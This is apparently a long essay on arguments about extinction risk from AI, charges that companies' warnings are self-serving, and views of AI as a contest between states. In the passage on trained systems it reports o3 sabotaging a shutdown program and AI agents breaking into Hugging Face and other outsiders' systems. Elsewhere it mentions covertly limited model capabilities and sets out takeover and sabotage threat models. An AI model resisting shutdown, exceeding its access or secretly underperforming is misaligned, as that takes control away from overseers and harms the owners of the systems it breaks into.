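Few people read the early papers. The idea spread mainly through a network around Yudkowsky's writing, now known as the rationalist community. Its members met on mailing lists in the early 2000s, then on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from 2009 on the website LessWrong. Most of his posts were about reasoning in general, such as weighing evidence and noticing one's own biases, and readers who came for that also came across the argument about AI. They studied the posts closely. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* (MinibearRex, 2011), for example, introduced one of them for a project in which volunteers re-read the whole series in order. Many other readers arrived through a long Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky wrote to teach the same habits of thought.

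Some rich people took up the idea, including the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who both gave money to the Singularity Institute. At its 2010 conference, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg made contact with Thiel, who became an early investor in their AI company, DeepMind.

A wider public heard the warning in 2014. That spring, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote an article that began with the Hollywood film *Transcendence* and warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as mere science fiction. Hawking later told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in early 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research.

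Musk and Sam Altman then helped found OpenAI, partly because of this fear. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was using Vinge's argument about bans as a reason to compete. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded a rival, Anthropic. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, because he had interested many of its builders in the subject and helped DeepMind get funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but people who took the warnings seriously did start several of the companies that now compete.

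### The quarrel over *The Terminator*

Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people answered more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he rejected the comparison because writers must entertain, which favours some futures over others. Bostrom had pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, however likely that may be, because they would not be fun to watch. A novelist also has to describe a single course of events in detail, while a forecaster can say that she does not know.

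Yudkowsky measured the evidence needed to justify that detail in bits. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to pick out one possibility among roughly a million trillion trillion. Someone who asks whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has started from one such possibility without evidence for choosing it. Few viewers believe that the film is a prophecy, but they use it as though it were history from another planet. Yudkowsky had done this himself in a discussion of a Vinge novel, when he defended a character by protesting that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the man was fictional.

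The blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) reports a reader's complaint that dismissing science fiction as irrational was the "latest gambit" of hard-core futurists, including Yudkowsky. The essay's rule is still fair, and it applies to sceptics too.

For years most advocates avoided *The Terminator*. In 2018 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that all sides were annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with it. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper, who takes the danger seriously, called robots with a deep loathing for humanity ridiculous on another podcast. She preferred to compare AI risk to the cigarette company Philip Morris.

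The pseudonymous skluug objected on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, that Skynet, the military network in *The Terminator*, acts to protect itself rather than out of hatred. In the first film it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its panicked operators try to shut it down. skluug called this instrumental convergence and argued that advocates who denied that their concerns resembled the film were confusing their listeners. The post also cited a journalist who had misunderstood Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher. Christiano had written about AI systems that seek "influence", which the journalist took to mean persuasion and contrasted with the film. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant.

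Other forum members objected that the film teaches people to fear humanoid robots, when the danger lies in intelligence, and that it shows a long war that humans can win. In *Followup on Terminator*, the same writer accepted the point about killer robots and withdrew the claim that avoiding the comparison was dishonest, but still thought extinction looked much more like *The Terminator* than like Philip Morris. One reader proposed testing such messages on the public instead of guessing.

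Yudkowsky and skluug can both be right, because *The Terminator* gives no evidence that AI is dangerous, but part of its plot illustrates the argument well. Piper's choice of a cigarette company shows that by 2021 some people who feared loss of control were already explaining it in terms of corporate conduct.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published the open letter of March 2023 that Gebru and Bender answered. The letter called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. It blamed an "out-of-control race" between AI companies, and also warned of propaganda and the automation of jobs. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky declined, writing in *Time* that the letter asked for too little. No leading company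 paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

The Center for AI Safety followed in May with a statement on extinction that left out causes and remedies, so the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could sign beside academics who wanted to restrain them. The signatures showed that fear of extinction had spread beyond LessWrong, but not that the signers agreed on how extinction might happen. Someone who expected terrorists to make a virus with AI could sign as readily as someone who expected the AI to escape.

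### How competition could cost people control

In 2013 Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precaution.

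Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and each cares only about winning. The weaker team takes no precautions. If the stronger team leads by 0.8, it can take precautions of almost 0.8 and still win, which leaves about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If it leads by only 0.1, it can take precautions of almost 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90 percent. The danger grows as the gap in skill narrows, even though neither team has become more reckless by nature. The danger falls if the teams mind less about losing to each other.

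The model explains why people in the safety field do not regard commercial rivalry as a separate and more sensible concern. But it assumes that a team which takes no precautions will certainly cause a disaster, which sceptics deny. If advanced AI is easy to control, companies can race to build it and the worst result is a poor product. Evidence that companies are racing therefore supports only the part of the view that says they will take too few precautions if the danger is real. It does not show whether the danger is real.

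Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, argue for both parts in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers grow a modern AI system rather than write it line by line. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a company several times more money than the last, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. If a company stops climbing, it leaves the money to its rivals, and its staff still die if a rival reaches the top. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore put little hope in one careful company and call for an international ban, enforced if necessary by military strikes on data centres.

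Military competition could work the same way. Suppose two navies can each let AI direct their missile defences. Waiting for an officer's approval delays the response by ten seconds, which may be enough to lose the ship, so both navies stop requiring approval. Neither can then safely restore the requirement unless the other does too. Wiener's point about speed applies here even without an intelligence explosion, and people can lose control without any system rebelling.

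Competition could also make people lose control gradually. In 2019 Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, described a future in which companies and governments use AI to improve whatever they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, while people become less able to get what they really want. A company under pressure from rivals has little time to check whether improving these measures also improves its work.

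### Thought experiments and trained systems

Critics reply that these warnings were about imaginary machines. Yudkowsky and Bostrom often reasoned about a system that pursued one explicit goal without limit. Developers train language models on an immense quantity of human writing and don't give them a single goal of that kind. A chatbot asked to plan a paperclip factory is likely to respond with ordinary business questions, such as the size of the budget. It can also correctly say that nobody wants the Earth turned into paperclips. Many readers of the early papers thought that getting a machine to understand this would be the hard part.

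Safety researchers usually answer that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it, just as a swindler can understand honesty. Companies have also begun to train models as agents, rewarding them for finished tasks, which makes them more like the systems in the early papers. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown program instead. When the researchers left out the instruction, it did so in 79 of 100. The simplest explanation is that training had rewarded the model for finishing problems, and it treated the shutdown as an obstacle, much as the shop's agent would. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to get a better score. Both cases support the claim that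 a system pursuing a goal can resist shutdown or break into other systems without malice. They do not show that a system could permanently prevent people from regaining control.

A second objection, which uses Yudkowsky's own essay against him, is that a paperclip maximiser is as much an invention as Skynet, and its inventor also chose the details. A thought experiment can show that a disaster is possible, but not how likely it is. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their conclusion does not depend on details, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to a leading chess program without being able to predict a single move. But people know this about chess programs from a great many games, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

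The forecasts have a mixed record. Good's predicted date of 1978 was wrong. Darrach (1970) quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and unimaginable power a few months later. Vinge's range, which runs to 2030, looks much better. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether a single small project might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected many firms to advance together, each building on the others' work, and the industry of 2026 looks more like his picture. On this point the safety field's argument has changed as well as been borne out. With several companies close together, it now depends less on a sudden leap by one of them and more on the pressure on all of them to cut precautions. Good and Vinge had both warned of that pressure before any of these companies existed.

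## The view that talk of extinction serves AI companies

Unlike most companies, AI companies have repeatedly told customers that their product might kill them, while selling more of it each year. Many critics conclude that the warnings must be good for business. Some think the warnings serve as advertising, because a machine that might end the world sounds powerful. Others think frightened governments will write rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put more weight on belief than on commercial motives, and attribute the warnings to an ideology that treats a godlike machine as humanity's destiny.

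People often combine these charges, though evidence for one may count against another. Someone can use a warning of extinction as advertising without believing it, while someone who does believe it may lose money as a result.

### Warnings as advertising

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. Newspapers described GPT-2 as an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2's stories tended to become incoherent within a page, but the episode had made a research project famous. The historian Lee Vinsel later coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but responds with alarm instead of wonder.

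The suspicion returned in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI talked of slowing down while they prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time, in initial public offerings (IPOs). In AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus said the talk came across as "pre-IPO marketing". Anthropic's share filing gives Marcus some support. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of the company's model, Claude, helps to build the next. Anthropic presented this process to investors as an advantage, although it has warned the public that the same process, taken far enough, might lead to people losing control of AI.

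According to The Week's *Anthropic*, the filing also contained 90 pages of risk factors, including "existential risks to humanity". American law requires a company selling shares to disclose the main risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out, so the warning is weaker evidence of advertising than it looks.

Some critics think the warnings help AI companies mainly by distracting from other problems. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems that kill people (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly complains that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of ordinary errors and misuse.

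For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI from eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent centred on an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12 percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The companies clearly had great influence over what reporters wrote about. But the study predates ChatGPT by four years. Much of the coverage also presented AI products as solutions to problems, so the study is better evidence of ordinary promotion than of promotion by fear.

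One weakness in the claim that talk of extinction is advertising is that customers want capable models, not ones that escape control. Anthropic seems to have recognised this in 2026, when its own models broke into outsiders' systems. It wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a "misconfiguration" and did not show that the models had bad goals. A company that wanted to advertise its models as dangerous is unlikely to have written that, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later backed away from the letter. The letter is also hard to reconcile with a charge by Morrow, Mascorro and Guthrie, in *What Anthropic Doesn’t Want You To Know*, that Anthropic calls its agents autonomous to escape responsibility for them, since a misconfiguration is the company's own mistake.

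### Warnings as a route to favourable rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. If a law required every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half and probably give up, leaving the large company with one less competitor.

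In 2023 Andrew Ng, an early sceptic about evil AI, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models. The investor Marc Andreessen borrowed a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both gained when the law stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from competition. His charge is more careful than Ng's because it can be true even if most of the people giving the warnings are honest.

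In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this accusation convenient for people who want AI to develop faster. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied, in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, that Amodei had never said this and that the transparency rules he wanted would also apply to Anthropic.

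Sacks and Huang have their own interests, since Sacks comes from venture capital and Huang sells AI chips. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have done much to spread the idea that AI safety is a "psyop" run for large technology companies. Critics of the industry share Sacks's suspicion that companies are writing the rules for their own benefit, but they want public authorities to write stricter rules, whereas Sacks wants fewer.

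How much a safety law burdens a start-up also depends on how legislators draft it. California's SB 1047, a safety bill of 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state's SB 53, which became law in 2025, puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. A start-up with $20 million would have fallen below both thresholds.

A company can also hold others back without any law. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly limited how well the model worked for AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

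### Warnings as ideology

Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence at all. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- **Transhumanism** seeks to improve human beings through technology, beyond their biological limits.
- **Extropianism** is a libertarian branch of transhumanism that grew up in California around 1990.
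- **Singularitarianism** looks forward to an intelligence explosion and tries to bring about a good one.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, hopes that people will merge with machines and spread through space.
- **Rationalism** here means the rationalist community around Yudkowsky.
- **Effective altruism** uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism** gives great moral weight to the very large number of people who might live in the far future.

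Gebru and Torres trace this bundle to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They argue that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition persist in the movement to build AGI, and that companies use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. In their view, people who expect paradise from AI and people who expect extinction belong in the same group, because both assume that a godlike machine is coming and that very little else matters as much.

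The history explains who paid for early work on AGI and why a few hundred people took it so seriously, but neither it nor the popularity of *The Terminator* can show that they were wrong. Globaia's online guide to the paper notes that not everyone near these movements holds all their beliefs. The movements include Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban, and people who want AGI as soon as possible. Yudkowsky could largely accept Gebru and Torres's proposal to leave AGI alone and build systems for defined tasks that engineers can test.

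Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for weaknesses in the arguments about existential risk from AI. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Several papers assumed that a machine would become conscious, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They adopt the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. Their criticism is fair to the papers they describe, but they leave out the blogs, books and commentaries that, as they observe, dominate this debate. They therefore miss much of what the AI safety field has written, including the argument about goals, which does not assume that a machine would be conscious.

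### How the companies' language changed

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk gave tens of millions of dollars, expecting it to stay a non-profit, according to ArcaMax. In 2019 it created a company that could take investment but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its board and took about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Musk sued over the change and lost, according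 to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He asked for a new agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licence of any developer that broke safety standards. He also suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. But he was not eager to discuss extinction. A senator quoted his 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and supposed he had meant the threat to jobs. Altman talked about jobs until Gary Marcus, sitting beside him, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear.

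By May 2025 OpenAI was raising up to $40 billion and planning data centres on an enormous scale. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, though he had proposed a very similar requirement two years earlier. He asked for more electricity, faster permits and a single national set of rules.

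The senators had also changed the subject. The 2023 hearing was about rules for AI, while the 2025 hearing was called "Winning the AI Race" and took place after a president who disliked regulation had taken office. Altman's testimony therefore shows mainly that he adapted to his audience.

Anthropic, by contrast, came to emphasise safety more. In 2024 Amodei told *Time* that he thought of it "less as an AI safety company" than as one devoted to public benefit, a remark Futurism repeated in *The CEO of Anthropic Has a Framed Picture of a Giant Robot*. The next year, in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, he said he was warning more forcefully because powerful systems were closer. Between March and July of that year, the company's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion. By the day of the share sale in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it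 will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, he was saying the company had had an "obsession with safety" from the start.

AI companies' warnings don't always grow with their revenue. Anthropic's did, but OpenAI's revenue was also growing fast in 2025, when Altman was talking about electricity rather than extinction. Each company seems to have said what suited its position, and Anthropic had distinguished itself from OpenAI by emphasizing safety.

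### Facts that fit the charge badly

Turing, Wiener and Good warned about AI when they had no AI products to sell. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, a remark quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. He said this months before OpenAI existed and seven years before ChatGPT. So companies did not invent the fear to sell chatbots, though they may have found a use for it since. This history does not answer the charge that they use the fear to influence rules. Gebru and Torres's explanation fits the history best, because in it the belief comes first, but the seven movements they describe cannot account for Wiener's worries about a checkers program.

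People have also given up good positions to warn about AI, which someone advertising a company would not usually do. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Fortune (2026) counted Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement of this kind since 2023. Albergotti, who says he has long experience of judging corporate talk, also thinks that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

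That rules out the crudest form of the advertising charge, in which everybody is pretending. It doesn't rule out Andreessen's version, in which self-interested "bootleggers" profit from the warnings of sincere "Baptists". The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI used Coxon's post to highlight their own safety work. Believers often make sacrifices, so sacrifice doesn't refute the charge of ideology or prove that a belief is true.

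The strongest evidence against the charge that AI companies wanted heavy rules to crush small rivals is their lobbying for lighter ones. In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents obtained by *Time*. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm backed a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation.

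This record better fits a narrower charge, that companies support rules they already meet and resist those that would constrain them. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety makes this charge against Anthropic. Anthropic never formally endorsed SB 1047, though after proposing changes it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It did endorse SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices.

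In 2026 someone leaked Anthropic's draft of a federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, answered that Congress should override the states only in return for a very strong national standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes him and replies that the draft contained no such standard.

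The warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. Groups suing five AI companies in November 2026 quote the executives' own statements as evidence that they knew of the danger. Donald Trump calls talk of such risks a "HOAX" designed to help China. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of possible "political backlash" over its views on safety. A company might accept these drawbacks for the publicity, but they make it harder to assume that companies issue the warnings simply because doing so is good for business.

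### The statement of November 2026

The charge of self-interest used to come mostly from people who thought extinction by AI far-fetched. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, people who think extinction likely made the same charge in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while it "races to build it first". It also says the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for rules that serve itself. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

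It had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers include Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL paper. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that both Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up, signed. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributes the range of signers partly to wording so vague that almost anyone could sign. As with the extinction statement of 2023, signing does not show that people agree about the danger. Soares thinks that nobody should build superintelligence, while Verdon presumably objects to Anthropic having it to itself.

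At least one signer had a business interest. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's company xAI, a competitor. The researcher Nathan Lambert, a critic of Anthropic, thought the text too strong and did not sign. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, written by an opponent of regulation, accused both Anthropic and the safety groups of seeking power over everyone else. The same accusation could be made against anyone who wants something from the government, which is a reason not to give it much weight.

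The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that such criticism came so late from within the AI safety field because researchers keep quiet for fear of losing grants and jobs. It describes Anthropic's leaders as "roughly" the field's "sole funder". That description is overstated, since Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have paid for much of the field, although both were also early investors in Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said that some organisations agreed in private but would not sign, for fear of harming their relationships or funding.

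### Anthropic's answer

UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement to *The National*. The next day, Amodei promised at the Nasdaq exchange to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would stay under human control. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* also reports a comparison he made on television, in which AI had made it possible to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and Anthropic had chosen 90 so that it could use the rest of its new capacity to build the model properly. By that comparison, Anthropic is moving 50 percent faster than before, but at less than half the speed AI allows.

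Amodei had answered the broader charge in October, in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin. He listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or friends, including its support for SB 53, a delay in releasing its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies and its quarrel with the Pentagon over limits on military use. He conceded that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for each. Calvin's own list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei listed hurt Anthropic, but still thinks the company's safety culture is inadequate.

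The sharpest dispute is over Anthropic's 2023 promise not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if that meant stopping while competitors continued. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It now says it will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that continuing would materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan denied that the change was a reversal.

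The 2013 model of an AI race and Altman's 2015 message to Musk rest on similar reasoning. A company would behave in much the same way whether it gave this reasoning sincerely or as an excuse, so the signers put little weight on Amodei's sincerity. Hendrycks warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

Anthropic also points to its structure, which it designed to protect its mission from shareholders. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The seven founders, each with shares worth more than $20 billion at the time of the sale, can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them.

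## The view that advanced AI is above all a contest between states

Many people in defence and foreign policy care more about which country Anthropic's founders work in than about whether they are sincere. They expect AI to determine which states grow rich and which can win wars, and they think a government that holds back its own companies will lose those advantages to a rival. Some of the best-known advocates of this view also think AI could escape human control, and regard that as one more reason for their country to stay ahead.

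### The case for staying ahead

No world government protects states from one another, so each has to rely on its own strength. Suppose the United States and China are both trying to build a superintelligence, and the United States stops. If China then loses control of its system, Americans die with everyone else, and if it keeps control, they have to accept China's terms. Advocates conclude that a country that stops alone gains no safety. Chinese officials can reason the same way, and neither government can be sure what the other is doing in secret.

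The conclusion is a little too strong. If two countries' projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. If one country stops, the chance falls to 10 percent, which nearly halves the risk of catastrophe. But the country that stops still faces the remaining risk, along with a rival that may soon be far stronger, and few governments would accept that trade.

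Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the case at length in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected AGI as soon as 2027, and Lawfare pointed out that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same forecast.

In his essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects a billion automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leading country might even be able to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before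 they could be launched. He expects China to compete by building power stations faster than America and stealing methods from poorly guarded American laboratories.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence for his view than it seems. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's weapons were so deadly partly because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig their tanks in properly. Building new weapons in quantity and training an army to use them also takes time, even if a machine designs them overnight.

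Aschenbrenner argues that safety depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose American researchers find, midway through an intelligence explosion, that they need six more months to make their systems safe. With a two-year lead, they can take the time and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, they would end up four months behind, so they would probably carry on regardless. The 2013 model of an AI race works in the same way.

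Aschenbrenner has little hope of a treaty on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the contest by cheating. He would therefore offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win, with a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

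In *IV. The Project* he predicts that the American government will take charge and that the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge (the scare quotes are his). *V. Parting Thoughts*, which closes the series, names his position "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead and that people must not botch the job. He credits the "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well cause human extinction, with seeing early that AGI was coming. But he calls their proposals naive, and thinks enthusiasts who want no restraint have failed to grasp how powerful AI will be.

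Aschenbrenner thus accepts the fear of losing control and uses it to argue for a faster national effort. He reasons that making AI safe takes time, that only a lead provides that time, and that only moving faster provides a lead. The last step is weak, because China may speed up in response, leaving both countries moving faster and the gap no wider. He also admits that whoever is behind will have a strong incentive to strike the leader's data centres first.

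### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a whole scheme on that incentive. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They reject a national crash programme, because satellites could easily spot the site and China would not wait to see whether the Americans dominated it or lost control. They think each power can instead count on the others to wreck any such attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would answer in kind. It works as follows:

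1. A state starts a project that could give it lasting dominance, most likely by handing AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research 100 times as fast as a person. If these sped up progress even tenfold, a decade of advances would take a year.
2. Rival states see a threat however the project turns out, because its makers will either lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else.
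3. The rivals spy on the project, for example by breaking into researchers' phones and office messages.
4. If they do not like what they find, they sabotage it. They might first pay an insider to corrupt the training data, or hack the chips so that they fail more often. Next they could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort they could bomb it or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
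5. The first state foresees all this and gives up the project, or never starts it.

Burying the data centre would not help much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building it underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and they say spies and hackers could still get in.

To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to state in advance which kinds of project would provoke which kinds of attack. They also want data centres far from cities, an end to chip smuggling, and inspections that distinguish data centres being used to pursue superintelligence from those running chatbots. AI systems might do the inspecting, since they could report a pass or fail without revealing secrets. Once relations are calmer, states could eventually develop superintelligence slowly and together.

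Hendrycks and colleagues measure the danger of a race by how much risk its leaders would accept. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to go ahead only if the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere was below three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials racing a rival to build advanced AI would accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of it.

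"Superintelligence Strategy" says it is describing a situation, not recommending attacks. That is hard to reconcile with its advice that states expand their stock of cyberattacks for use against AI projects. Its comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, because a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one, while a nuclear strike is hard to mistake for anything else. A nervous government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

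*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that sabotage can slow AI progress but is unlikely to stop it for good. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, had much the same effect on Iran's nuclear programme. If companies learned to keep hackers out, missiles would be the only threat left, which would make the stand-off far more dangerous. The paper still finds deterrence worth considering because it slows both sides instead of speeding them up, as a race does.

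In this scheme, losing control of AI is a harm that one state does to another, which gives the other state a reason for sabotage. Other security writers also treat loss of control as part of a contest between states. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an escaped superintelligence that no army could defeat and concludes that America must mobilise completely. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" with which the free world can both win the race and avert extinction. But if no army can defeat such a system, mobilisation helps only if it keeps anyone from losing control, and it is disputed whether a national race would do that.

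### Weapons that choose their own targets

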